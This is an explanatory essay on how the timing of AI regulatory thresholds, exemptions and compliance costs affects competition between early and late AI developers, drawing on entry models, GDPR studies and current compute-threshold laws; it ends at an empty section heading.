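# The Timing of AI Regulatory Thresholds and Whether Late Rules Entrench Early Movers

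## What it would mean for a late rule to entrench early movers

Laws on advanced AI take effect on a set date and apply only above a threshold of computing power, revenue, spending or capability. Some companies cross the threshold before the law exists, and others cross it afterwards. Economists studied whether this order gives the first group a lasting advantage in the cement, pharmaceutical and telephone industries long before anyone asked the same question about AI.

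Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, are equally able. In August 2024 Alder finishes training a large language model, a program that learns to produce text from many examples, and starts selling access to it. In August 2025 a law regulating such models takes effect. Birch finishes a similar model, at a similar cost, in August 2026. Before its first sale, Birch may have to pay for documentation and outside auditors, prove that the model passed certain tests, or wait while an authority reviews the results. Alder did none of this before its first sale. Depending on how lawmakers wrote the law, Alder may now have to meet the same requirements as Birch, meet them at a later date, or meet none of them.

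The EU AI Act contains a version of this contrast. Under *Article 111*, companies whose general-purpose models reached the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. Models released after the first date got no such delay. Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* calls the provision sensible because preparing to comply takes a great deal of time and effort. The delay applies to the model rather than the company, so Alder's next model would not get it.

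### The terms

According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), governments use thresholds to put heavier duties on some companies and spare others, often to avoid discouraging innovation. For AI, the usual measure is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU presumes that a model above 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in 2025, used 10^26. Any such threshold is crude because most risks rise smoothly, with no jump at a particular point. A fixed threshold also becomes outdated as training compute grows. The compute used to train the largest models doubled about every six months over 13 years, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). At that rate, many developers will exceed a threshold that almost none could reach a few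 years earlier.

Alder is an early mover because it had passed the threshold when the rule took effect. Birch, which reaches the threshold afterwards, is an entrant. A rule is late if it takes effect after some firms have built and sold what it regulates. By that definition, practically all law on large AI models is late, but a rule that comes one year after the first sale may have quite different effects from one that comes ten years after.

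Grandfathering means fully or partly exempting whatever existed before a rule, either temporarily or permanently. Stavins (2005), in *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*, found the practice throughout American law and gave the usual reasons for it. Building pollution controls into a new plant tends to cost less than adding them to an old one, changing the rules midway seems unfair, and existing plants have owners and workers who vote and lobby, while unbuilt plants do not. The cost argument applies only partly to AI. A developer that kept poor records of its training data may find them very hard to reconstruct, but testing a finished model should cost about the same whether it went on sale last month or two years ago.

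Entrenchment is a lasting advantage that early movers would not have without the rule. If Alder outsells Birch because customers already know Alder, the rule did not cause that advantage. If Alder's exemption runs out before Birch has lost any customers because of it, Alder's advantage did not last.

### Two meanings of "barrier to entry"

Much of the argument about regulation and competition depends on what counts as a barrier to entry, and economists have never agreed on a definition. Joe Bain wrote in 1956 that a barrier exists to the extent that established firms can keep their prices above competitive levels without attracting new ones. George Stigler defined it in 1968 as a production cost that firms entering an industry must bear and established firms do not.

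*Sunk Costs and Antitrust Barriers to Entry* (Schmalensee, 2004) compares the two with a small model. As an illustration in dollars, suppose that at a price of P dollars customers buy 1 − P billion units of a service, and that extra units cost nothing to supply. To enter the market, a firm must first spend a sum that it cannot recover by leaving, called a sunk cost. A lone seller does best by charging 50 cents, which brings in $250 million. If a second firm enters and each chooses its output in light of the other's, the price drops to about 33 cents and each takes in about $111 million.

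Now suppose the sunk cost is $120 million for every firm. Alder paid it and clears $130 million. Birch would lose $9 million if it paid, so it stays out. This is not a barrier to entry by Stigler's definition, because Alder and Birch faced the same cost, but it is one by Bain's, because Alder can charge 50 cents for a unit that costs it 24 cents in total and no one enters to undercut it.

The reverse is also possible. Suppose Alder paid nothing and every newcomer must pay $30 million. Under Stigler's definition, this is a barrier. Yet three newcomers can enter at a profit, since four sellers take in $40 million each, and the price falls to 20 cents. Schmalensee concludes that antitrust analysis should measure the entrant's own cost, because what the established firm once paid doesn't affect whether anyone else enters.

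That seems right for antitrust. But a question about dates needs Stigler's narrower definition, because a date can divide firms only by making them face different costs. Under that definition, a barrier to entry is a cost that Birch must bear and that Alder does not or did not bear. If such a cost exists, we still have to ask, as Bain and Schmalensee do, whether it is large enough to keep anyone out.

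Rules can hold back new entrants by delaying them as well as by raising their expenses. The US Federal Trade Commission ruled in 1985 that the market for carburetor repair parts had no barriers to entry in Stigler's sense, but conceded that the public cares whether competitors arrive sooner or later. McAfee and Mialon (2004) describe this case in *Barriers to Entry in Antitrust Analysis* and propose a separate category, the "antitrust" barrier, for any cost that delays entry and thereby leaves society worse off. A year in an approval queue would fit this definition. Uncertainty about the law might too, because a firm about to make an investment it can't recover has reason to wait until it knows more.

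### Four effects that people run together

The complaint that regulation has entrenched the leaders can mean several different things. Changing one feature of Alder's and Birch's situation at a time distinguishes these meanings.

| Situation | What Alder owes | What Birch owes | What the row isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No law | Nothing | Nothing | The head start that Alder has anyway |
| A law in force before either of them began | Full cost, before its first sale | Full cost, before its first sale | Compared with no law: the effect of having a rule |
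| A law from August 2025, for every model on sale | Full cost, a year after its first sale | Full cost, before its first sale | Compared with the earlier law: the effect of the date |
| The same law, with existing models exempt | Nothing for its existing model | Full cost, before its first sale | Compared with the law for every model: the effect of the exemption |

An early mover's lead can be large without any help from lawmakers, and it can also shrink. In an October 2024 working paper, Korinek and Vipra wrote that OpenAI's GPT-4 had been well ahead of every other model a year earlier, but that 14 companies had since produced models that beat the original GPT-4 on a popular leaderboard. OpenAI still had a significant lead in users and revenue, which they attributed to its being first. Its rival Anthropic overtook it in sales in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures in PYMNTS's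 *Anthropic Beats OpenAI in Revenue for First Time* (2026). Landymore's *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026) reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, no higher than two months before. Being first did not keep OpenAI in front, but Anthropic was also selling large models before these laws applied, so its success is no evidence that a new entrant could do the same.

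Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that the United States never regulated the problems of older technology markets, including search engines, app stores and cloud services, and that extreme concentration followed. If they are right, a market can become concentrated without a rule causing it.

A rule affects competition mainly through fixed compliance costs, which do not grow with sales and so take a larger share of a small firm's revenue. A bill of $2 million is 0.2 percent of revenue for a billion-dollar company and 20 percent for a startup that sells $10 million a year. *Regulations Can Create the Monopolies They're Meant to Prevent*, from the free-market Washington think tank R Street, gives this example, but its main case is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. Within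 a week, concentration among suppliers of web technology rose 17 percent as websites dropped the smaller ones. Small IT firms later lost 12 percent of their profits, while large ones lost 4.6 percent.

These numbers do not quite show that rules protect whoever came first, though people often cite them as proof. The small suppliers that lost business were already in the market when the law took effect, so in the terms above they were early movers, and they suffered because they were small. R Street's banking example is similar. The number of American community banks fell by 30 percent between 2012 and 2019, after the Dodd-Frank financial reform, but those were existing banks, and their number had been falling for decades. Brookings' *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* also points out that regulations seldom change in isolation, so it is hard to separate their effects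 from those of other changes at the time.

The date of the law matters in itself only if the unregulated period gave Alder a lasting advantage. Once a law covers every model on sale, Alder and Birch must meet the same requirements. Alder pays out of a year's revenue and Birch pays out of its investors' money, but in Schmalensee's model that makes no difference, because Birch's decision depends on its costs and expected earnings. To have a lasting effect, the head start must have changed one of these. Customers who will not switch from Alder would reduce what Birch can earn, and Alder's influence over the drafting of the law might raise Birch's costs.

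An exemption makes early movers' costs differ from newcomers' by design, without any such chain of events. Only a late rule can include one, because something must already exist to be exempted, but lawmakers don't have to include it. Stavins explains that existing firms like exemptions because strict standards can raise prices across an industry, and the extra profit lasts only if something keeps newcomers from competing it away. He also notes that exemptions do the most damage where the exempt equipment lasts for a very long time, as power plants and buildings do. By that reasoning, exempting an AI model that its developer replaces within a year or two would do less damage.

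Only the date and the exemption relate to lateness. If a law's fixed cost leaves room for only one seller, the law will keep Birch out even if it bound Alder from the first day. Changing the date would not prevent this kind of entrenchment.

### The two rival claims

Some argue that early rules do the harm. Raghuram Rajan, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, argues in Chicago Booth's *AI Doesn’t Need One-Size-Fits-All Regulation* (2025) that early rules impose compliance costs on young companies before anyone knows what the technology is good for, and stifle the trial and error that improves it. He adds that a small sector has little political influence, so the firms it threatens dominate the debate, as banks did over cryptocurrency. *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, contains a related warning that newcomers do much of the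 innovating in digital markets, and that detailed rules risk locking in whatever technology or business model exists when officials write them.

Small companies make much the same argument themselves. Axios (2026) reported on a New York roundtable where founders said that 50 different sets of state rules could kill small teams, and that giving big companies early access to new models would leave startups further behind. A startup lobby sponsored the event. The founders' complaints were mostly about company size and the number of rules, and hardly about when the rules arrive.

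The other camp says that waiting does the harm. Rajan also holds this view. He writes that American authorities wait until an industry is big enough to matter, and by then it is strong enough to shape the rules. Callander (2025) gives the full argument in *Regulating AI*. The harms of a new technology show up mostly in use, so a government learns how to regulate it by letting it spread. But while the government learns, the industry grows and gains money, jobs and public sympathy that it can turn into votes. The firms that enter the market first also enter politics first, and can lobby for technical standards that suit their own approach. Later firms see this and copy that approach to avoid becoming a target. Callander's chapter is theoretical, and its one example is the crypto industry, which became the largest political donor in the 2024 American elections.

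This second claim contains two different predictions. Rajan expects late rules to be too weak. Robertson, who studied new financial products such as money market funds in *Timing the Regulatory Tightrope*, similarly worries that a constituency will become so attached to a product that regulators can no longer restrict it. But a weak rule is cheap to comply with for Birch as well as for Alder, so it may be bad for the public and still let competitors enter. Only Callander's version, in which the first firms shape the rules to disadvantage later ones, predicts entrenchment.

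The two camps also do not strictly contradict each other. A fixed cost can drive out some small firms whether a rule comes early or late, and a late rule can also include an exemption or a standard that favors early movers.

### What would count as evidence

Evidence for the claim about early rules would be a fall in the number of new developers after a rule takes effect, compared with similar places or products that the rule does not cover. Rajan cites Europe, which has a comprehensive AI law and no leading AI company. But the EU enacted its AI Act in August 2024, when the American leaders were already established, so the Act cannot have produced the gap, although older European rules may have contributed to it.

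The cement industry provides the best model for the claim about late rules. After Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1990, existing cement plants had to apply for operating permits, but new plants also had to get an additional environmental certification, which industry sources estimated at $5 million to $10 million. Ryan (2012), in *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry*, estimated the industry's costs before and after the change and found that the sunk cost of entry had risen markedly while other costs had not. Ryan then simulated the industry under both sets of costs. Buyers and would-be entrants lost, and existing producers gained, because fewer competitors entered. The overall loss was roughly $0.8 billion to $3.2 billion, not counting any benefit from cleaner air. An ordinary compliance-cost study, which holds the number of firms fixed, would have shown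 existing producers losing.

The result depends on a model of how cement companies behave, since nobody can observe the industry as it would have been without the amendments. It still includes everything needed to show entrenchment: a cost that fell on newcomers, fewer newcomers as a result, a gain for existing companies, and a comparison with a world in which the rule did not change. Showing that an AI law entrenched early movers would require similar evidence from around the date of the law. If developers that cross the threshold after that date take customers from earlier developers, the law has not entrenched anyone, even if its exemptions are generous.

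## How a compliance cost changes the number of firms

Ryan's cement study assumes that a company enters a market only when it expects to earn back the cost of entering. A simple model based on this assumption can show how the date of a law changes the number of firms.

### A small model of entry

Suppose n equally capable firms sell the same service, and each earns S/(n+1)², where S is the size of the market. Earnings here mean a firm's expected revenue minus its running costs, before any up-front cost. With S equal to $1 billion, this formula gives Alder's $250 million as the only seller and the $111 million that each of two sellers earned. Each firm's earnings fall quickly as n rises because more firms share the customers and competition lowers the price.

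Before it sells anything, a firm must pay K to build its product. If a law applies, it must also pay F to comply. Both are one-time sunk costs. A firm enters if its earnings will at least cover these costs. Let S be 144, K be 4 and F be 5. These numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic and are not estimates of what any real law costs.

With no law, five firms enter. Each earns 144/36, or 4, which exactly covers K. A sixth firm would reduce each firm's earnings to 144/49, about 2.9, so it does not enter.

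If the law is in force before anyone enters, entering costs 9. Three firms can each earn that much (144/16 = 9), but a fourth would cut each firm's earnings to about 5.8.

Now suppose the law arrives after five firms have entered, and applies to all of them. Each has already spent K and can't recover it by leaving, so it stays only if its earnings cover F. Five firms would earn 4 each and owe 5, so one leaves. The other four earn about 5.8 each, which covers F, so they stay, although none would have entered if it had expected to earn 5.8 and pay 9 in total.

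If the late law exempts existing firms, all five stay, earn 4 each and pay nothing more. A sixth firm would have to pay 9 to earn 2.9, so it would not enter.

At this point a late law looks better for customers than an early one, because it leaves four or five sellers instead of three. If nobody would buy the service at a price of 12, the formula implies a price of 12/(n+1) with n sellers. Customers then pay 3 under the early law, 2.40 under a late law that applies to everyone, and 2 under a late law with an exemption.

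Then the market doubles, because twice as many people want the service.

| Situation | Firms when S = 144 | Firms when S = 288 | Newcomers | Earnings per firm when S = 288 | Price when S = 288 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No law | 5 | 7 | 2 | 4.5 | 1.50 |
| Law in force before anyone entered | 3 | 4 | 1 | 11.5 | 2.40 |
| Late law for every firm | 4 | 4 | 0 | 11.5 | 2.40 |
| Late law, existing firms exempt | 5 | 5 | 0 | 8 | 2.00 |

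New firms enter if there is no law or if the law was there from the start, but not under either late law. If the late law applies to everyone, a fifth firm would earn 8 and have to pay 9. If existing firms are exempt, a sixth firm would earn 5.9 and have to pay 9. The five exempt firms earn 8 each. Without a law, two more firms would have joined them, and they would have earned 4.5 each.

The version of a law that leaves the most firms in a market may not be the one that leaves it most open to newcomers. The exemption leaves more sellers and a lower price than either of the other two versions. But all of those sellers were in the market before the law, and Birch would have to pay 9 to join them, where each of them paid 4. The exemption might reasonably appeal to someone who cares about this year's prices, but perhaps not to someone who thinks the best developer may not exist yet.

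The number of newcomers can also be misleading. One firm enters after the early law partly because that law had already kept two firms out. Neither late law shuts newcomers out forever. Once S reaches 324, there is room for five firms under all three versions of the law, and each further firm then enters at the same market size under any of them. From that point the law's date no longer affects the number of firms, but the cost F still does, since a market of that size with no law would have eight. A market has to grow 2.25 times to get from 144 to 324, which takes about 14 months if it doubles every year and almost 17 years if it grows 5 percent a year. In this model, then, a late law does the most lasting damage to entry in slow-growing industries such as cement. AI has not grown slowly so far.

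### What the model leaves out

The firms in the model are identical, unlike real firms. If Birch had a much better product than the early movers, it would earn more than its equal share and might enter despite the cost. The model also leaves out innovation. The table counts a seventh firm that sells the same thing slightly cheaper the same as one with a new idea, though keeping out the latter would harm the public much more.

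The model also assumes that spending F brings no benefits. A real rule might prevent accidents, or make customers confident enough to buy a product that they would otherwise avoid. If the early law raised S from 144 to 324, the market would have room for five firms at the full cost of 9, as many as in the smaller market with no law. This calculation shows how large the increase in demand would have to be, but whether AI rules increase demand in this way is an empirical question.

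The model treats the compliance cost F as a single payment, but firms usually have to complete audits and reports every year. When the law applies to everyone, early movers must keep paying these recurring costs too, so they have less of an advantage over newcomers than they would with a one-time cost. An exemption, however, is worth more the longer it lasts.

The five original firms also did not know a law was coming. If firms foresee both the exemption and the doubling of the market, more of them will enter before the date. Seven can do so profitably, since each pays 4 and earns 4.5, and the market ends up as it would have been with no law. A long notice period could undo much of the harm of an exemption, at least for firms with the money to move early.

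### When a firm gains from a rule that costs it money

Four firms survive the late law that applies to everyone. In the market of 144, each earns 5.8 and pays 5 to comply, which leaves 0.8. Each would have kept 4 without the law, so the law hurts them. In the market of 288, each earns 11.5 and keeps 6.5 after paying 5, compared with 4.5 without the law. They gain despite the compliance cost because the law drove out one competitor and kept two others from entering. Whether Alder should welcome such a law depends on how fast Alder expects the market to grow.

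*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) contrasts the strategy economists know by that name with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells cheaply to drive others out. A predator loses money now in the hope of recovering it later, and the plan fails if its rivals stay in the market. A firm that raises its rivals' costs can gain immediately, even if they all stay, because they have to charge more or sell less.

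In one model of raising rivals' costs, a dominant firm competes with many small firms that take the market price as given. The dominant firm serves the customers the small firms leave over, which economists call its residual demand. According to the thesis *Raising rivals fixed costs*, raising rivals' costs is profitable if residual demand rises by more than the dominant firm's own average cost. Small firms and customers may end up better or worse off.

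A hypothetical example shows how a fixed compliance cost can meet that condition. A large firm sells 10 million units a year at $10 each. Its small competitors sell 1 million units each and just break even at that price. A new rule then costs every firm $1 million a year, so the small firms need $11 a unit to break even. If enough of them leave for the price to reach $11, the large firm spends 10 cents more on each unit and collects a dollar more. Its annual profit rises by $9 million, or somewhat less if the higher price puts off some customers. Michael Maloney and Robert McCormick applied similar reasoning to pollution rules in 1982, arguing that a standard can raise profits across an industry if it restricts output enough to raise the price by more than the average cost of complying.

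Firm size determines who gains in this example, regardless of when each firm entered the market. The small firms lose even if they entered first, and a large newcomer would gain as much as a large early mover. A firm's gain also does not prove that it asked for the rule, since a company can profit from a law it opposed.

### What happened after Europe's privacy law

The GDPR is a fair test of a late rule that applies to existing firms as well as new ones. The EU passed it in April 2016 and began enforcing it on May 25, 2018, more than 20 years after websites had started to use outside technology suppliers. Firms have to limit the personal data they handle, let people see and delete it, and often ask for consent. Fines can reach 4 percent of worldwide revenue.

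*Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) studies the vendors that supply websites with advertising, visitor statistics, video hosting and similar services. When someone opens a web page, the browser contacts these vendors' servers, so software can record which vendors a site uses. The researchers scanned the home pages of more than 27,000 popular websites through a French internet connection, once just before the deadline and 13 more times by early December.

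Within a week the average site had gone from 14.5 vendors to 12.4, and about three quarters of the drop came within days of the deadline. Sites mostly kept the big vendors. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index measures concentration by adding up the squares of all market shares in percent, so ten equal firms score 1,000 and a monopoly scores 10,000. The index for all vendors rose from 146 to 171, the 17 percent increase that R Street quotes. This is equivalent to going from about 68 equal-sized vendors to 58. Among advertising vendors, the equivalent fall was from about 29 to 23. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's and then dropped one kept Google's 98.9 percent of the time. Google and Facebook accounted for the whole increase in concentration, and among all the other vendors it fell by 6 percent.

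Concentration rose by 19.8 percent among sites that used a consent or cookie-notice tool and by 16.5 percent among sites that did not, so the websites' own choices probably mattered more than their visitors'. This gives little support to R Street's argument that part of the big platforms' advantage comes from consent, because people will click "yes" for a company they know and hesitate over one they don't.

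The numbers also don't fit the entry model very well. The small vendors lost ground because their customers, the websites, faced a legal risk for every vendor they used and cut that risk by dropping the ones they needed or trusted least, not because the vendors couldn't afford F. For a small vendor, this is like a sudden fall in S. An AI law could work the same way if companies that buy AI models become liable for what the models do, because a cautious buyer may then want a supplier with a long record and a large legal department.

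By December most of the effect had disappeared. The average site was back to about 14.6 vendors, and overall concentration was only 0.6 percent above its May level. The main exception was advertising, the category regulators had watched most closely, where sites still used 6.3 percent fewer vendors than before and the market was 6.3 percent more concentrated. Johnson and colleagues had no comparison group, because websites outside Europe also changed how they treated European visitors. They therefore trust the first-week figures more than the later ones, since vendor use had already been growing and other changes had less time to affect the early figures.

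The reason for the recovery is unclear. Websites may have overreacted and then found cheaper ways to comply. But regulators fined nobody over these practices until December 2020, when France fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million, so websites may simply have noticed that nothing happened to those that ignored the law. If so, the episode is weak evidence about a law that a regulator enforces from the first day. The recovery does show that the 17 percent figure, which people often quote without its date, describes one week.

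### Did the privacy law stop new apps?

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied entry directly by tracking 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store every quarter from July 2016 to October 2019. Its theory of entry matches the model of S, K and F in its main point. The developer of a new app has to guess its revenue and compare that with the full cost of building it legally. The owner of an existing app already knows its revenue and compares it only with the cost of making the app comply. The law should therefore drive out existing apps with few users when it takes effect, and discourage new ones as soon as developers expect it.

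Something like this seems to have happened. The number of apps in the store peaked at 2.8 million at the end of 2017 and fell by about a third within a year. The number of apps leaving rose from about 100,000 a quarter to 600,000 in the second quarter of 2018. After the law took effect, the number of new apps per quarter fell by 47 percent.

The third of apps that disappeared accounted for only 3.3 percent of all usage, so their users lost little. The missing new apps mattered more, though a count of the apps in the store would miss most of that loss. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40 percent, almost as much as the total number of new apps. This suggests that developers could not tell in advance which apps would succeed, so the law deterred promising apps as well as hopeless ones. Janßen and colleagues estimate that the drop in entry would in the long run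 reduce the benefit users get from apps by about a third, not counting any gain in privacy.

*The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?* (2022), published a month after the study, disputes its figure for departures and points to another cause, a clean-up by Google. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to work with recent versions of Android, and it removed those whose developers did not update them. Google's store had gone ten years without a removal on that scale. The number of apps started to fall in late March 2018, when more than 116,000 disappeared in a single day, almost two months before the GDPR applied. Apple's store, which had always removed old apps, saw no comparable collapse.

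The objection that Google's own policies, rather than the law, drove apps out seems strong. Janßen and colleagues argue that Google's policy changes came either well before the law or long after it, but they do not discuss the Android requirement. They also note that 30 percent of the apps that asked for sensitive data left within a quarter, against 16 percent of the others. Google was removing apps for privacy violations too, so this pattern fits either explanation. Apps by European developers left at about the same rate as apps from India, Japan and four other distant countries. Janßen and colleagues take this as a sign that the law reached everywhere, but a worldwide purge by Google would have produced the same result.

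The fall in entry is harder to blame on Google, because the number of new apps also halved in Apple's store. The fall also lasted. In 2020 about 60,000 new apps a quarter appeared in Google's store, compared with roughly 200,000 before the law. It is unclear how much of this the law caused. Entry had started to fall before May 2018. Developers may have been anticipating the law, or the market may have been maturing and new ideas running out. Europe brings in less than a fifth of the Play Store's revenue, so a European law would have to deter developers very strongly to halve entry worldwide. When Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German developers in October 2019, one in seven had removed an app because of the law and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. Those answers suggest a real effect, though probably a smaller one than the headline numbers.

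This evidence doesn't show how much the law's date mattered. A privacy law in force when the first app stores opened would also have raised the cost of every new app, and might have discouraged just as many. To measure the effect of the date, we would need to compare this market with a similar one that had the same law from the start, and no such market exists.

### Do the smallest firms always pay the most?

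The smallest firms do not always spend the largest share of their revenue on compliance. They would if every compliance cost were fixed, like the $10 million startup in R Street's example.

Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, estimated the share of wages that American firms spend on complying with regulations of every kind. They used descriptions of almost 20,000 work tasks to identify those that involve regulation, then combined these with government data on jobs and pay at 1.2 million workplaces between 2002 and 2014. The average firm spent between 1.3 and 3.3 percent of its wages on compliance, with the higher figure using a broader definition of compliance. The national total in 2014 was as much as $239 billion.

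The share of wages that firms spend on compliance rises with firm size up to about 500 employees and then falls. Firms with around 500 employees spend a share 47 percent higher than the smallest firms do and 18 percent higher than the largest. The same pattern appears among firms within a single industry and among firms that operate in only one state.

Fixed costs seem to explain the falling part of the curve. Large firms hire specialists to do work that other employees would otherwise do badly and part-time. The share of compliance work that specialists handle almost triples between firms of 50 people and firms of 5,000. The rising part comes mostly from rules that exempt small firms or require less of them. Trebbi and colleagues also tested whether inspectors leaving small firms alone contributes to the rise, and found no sign that it does.

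These results show that small firms don't always pay the most, but they don't refute the entry model. They cover only existing firms, so they leave out founders who looked at the rules and gave up. Trebbi and colleagues don't separately measure F, the one-time cost of learning the rules and setting up a compliance system. They also leave out payments to outside lawyers and consultants, and a ten-person company is more likely to hire a lawyer for a week than to employ one.

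An average across all rules can also hide the ones that make too little allowance for firm size, or none. R Street cites the Food and Drug Administration's own analysis of the 2011 food safety law, which found that farms with $25,000 to $250,000 in yearly sales spend 6 percent of those sales on compliance.

Exempting small firms makes entry cheaper but delays part of the cost until the firm grows. The compliance share is highest for firms of about 500 people, roughly when a successful young company begins to compete with the largest ones. If Birch started out exempt, it would face the full cost at that point, while Alder, with several thousand employees, could already spread the same work over a much larger payroll.

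## Which developers an AI threshold catches, and how that changes

Small firms are exempt from AI rules below a threshold, which lawmakers have set at quite different levels. Most thresholds are based on the number of operations used to train a model, and some also depend on the developer's revenue or spending. The thresholds stay fixed until someone amends them, but the price of an operation and what a developer can achieve with it change every year. A threshold that only one developer could reach when lawmakers chose it may apply to a second a few years later, or may no longer apply to either.

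### The thresholds in force and proposed

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier AI, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank AEI. Congress has not, and its proposal closest to the state laws is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced on July 23, 2026 with Democratic support (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor as of mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

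| Law or bill | Status in early December 2026 | Threshold | Main duties above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties began in August 2025 | 10^25 operations (presumed systemic risk) | Test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, protect it from theft |
| EU AI Act, for firms that modify someone else's model | Commission guidelines of July 2025 | One third of the original model's training compute | The duties of a model's provider, for the modification |
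| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new frontier model, report critical safety incidents |
| | | The same, plus over $500 million revenue in the previous year | Also publish and follow a safety framework |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Signed, takes effect in January 2027 | 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million revenue | Close to California's |
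| Illinois, SB 315 | Signed in July 2026 | Large AI companies | Risk framework, yearly independent audit |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new frontier model, report critical safety incidents |
| | | The same, plus over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending in 36 months | Also publish and follow a safety framework, register, undergo a yearly independent audit |
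| | | The same, plus over $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion AI spending in 36 months | Also pay a licensed outside organization for ongoing assessment |

Illinois modeled its law on the other two states' laws, Dougherty reported in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). ABC7 Chicago reported the yearly audit in *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026).

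The state laws may not last. The FRONTIER Act has a clause that would stop states from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties for catastrophic AI risk, and the lawmakers' *Section-by-Section Summary* names all three laws as targets. California is still building its system. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) lists which companies to cover among the choices the state faces as it puts SB 53 into practice. In November, the Governor of California announced next steps on mandatory safety standards in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

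The European threshold, unlike the American ones, is only a presumption. The developer of a model trained with more than 10^25 operations can argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below 10^25 if its abilities or reach justify it. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act allow neither, so a model trained with 9×10^25 operations is not a frontier model under them, whatever its abilities.

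Thresholds can also catch firms that modify other firms' models. Suppose Birch downloads a free model trained with 6×10^25 operations. Under the one-third rule, Birch takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than 2×10^25 operations to modify the model, which few startups would do. If Birch can't find out how much compute the original took, the guidelines set the cutoff at a third of the legal threshold, or about 3.3×10^24 operations.

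The House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has no minimum of this kind. It counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specialized data set. If Birch took a free model trained with 2×10^26 operations and added a little training of its own, the total would be above 10^26, and Birch might count as a frontier developer. But a regulator could also reasonably conclude that Birch has no obligations because it did not train the original model. The bill would require officials to define a "substantial modification" within 180 days, which might settle the question. Until then, the startups with the least money for lawyers would have the hardest time knowing whether the law applies to them.

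### Cheaper chips bring smaller firms over the threshold

A training run of 10^26 operations would cost roughly $139 million if renting a chip costs $2 an hour, and $208 million at $3 an hour. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can do about 10^15 operations a second at the precision developers often use for training. In practice a large training run might achieve 40 percent of that, or 1.44×10^18 operations an hour per chip, so reaching 10^26 would take about 70 million chip-hours.

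Suppose that a dollar buys 30 percent more operations each year, which is about the long-run pace for AI chips. The $139 million run then costs $82 million after two years and $49 million after four. The decline won't be this smooth, because rental prices can rise temporarily when chips are scarce. But over several years, a run of 10^26 operations should become affordable for companies that could not have paid for one when California passed its law.

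This matters for Birch because the cost of complying doesn't fall with the price of chips. Suppose, for illustration, that the duties above the threshold cost $10 million. That adds 7 percent to a run costing $139 million and about 20 percent to one costing $49 million. In the entry model, K shrinks while F stays the same, so compliance makes up a growing share of a newcomer's costs.

In *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* (2025), Guido Appenzeller and Matt Perault of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz use this kind of drift to argue against compute thresholds. They write that in 2023 the campaign group Pause AI proposed requiring government approval for any model with more than a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Two years later, free models with as many as 670 billion parameters were in wide use. By then, that threshold would have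 covered nearly every developer with a commercially viable model.

The example is a little misleading about the laws in the table, since a billion parameters was not a high threshold even in 2023. Appenzeller and Perault also estimate that as much as 90 percent of the cost of developing a model comes before the final training run, in research, data preparation and failed attempts. This weakens the case that small firms will soon pass 10^26. At 90 percent, a firm that can afford a $139 million run has probably spent more than a billion dollars in total, and even with a $49 million run the total would be nearly half a billion. That is a lot of money for a startup, though investors have given AI startups more.

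### Better algorithms let strong models stay below it

The second kind of drift works in the opposite direction. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, such as better training data or more efficient designs. Suppose these improvements cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to a sixth each year. If today's best model took 10^26 operations to train, matching it would take 1.7×10^25 next year and 2.8×10^24 the year after.

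The table combines the two trends, using the price assumptions above.

| Years from now | Cost of a 10^26 run | Operations needed to match today's 10^26 model | Cost of matching it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $139 million | 10^26 | $139 million |
| 1 | $107 million | 1.7×10^25 | $18 million |
| 2 | $82 million | 2.8×10^24 | $2.3 million |
| 3 | $63 million | 4.6×10^23 | $0.3 million |

After about 15 months, a developer could match today's model without reaching even the EU's threshold. The costs in the last column cover only the final run and apply only if the developer knows the improved methods. Leading companies keep many of these methods secret, so a newcomer may improve more slowly. If the yearly gain were threefold, matching today's model in two years would take 1.1×10^25 operations, just above the EU's threshold and far below the American ones.

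A firm willing to stay a year or two behind the leaders may never reach 10^26, so the American thresholds do little to protect Alder from it. They also protect the public less over time, because a model risky enough to regulate in 2026 will be just as risky in 2028, when the law may not cover developers who copy it.

A newcomer like Birch that wants to build the best model in the world can't catch the leaders by matching what they sold two years ago. The leaders benefit from better algorithms too, and many of them put the savings into an even stronger model. If the largest models of 2028 take far more than 10^26 operations, Birch will have to cross the threshold to compete with them, and by then it will be one of the smaller firms above it.

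### Claude models below the threshold

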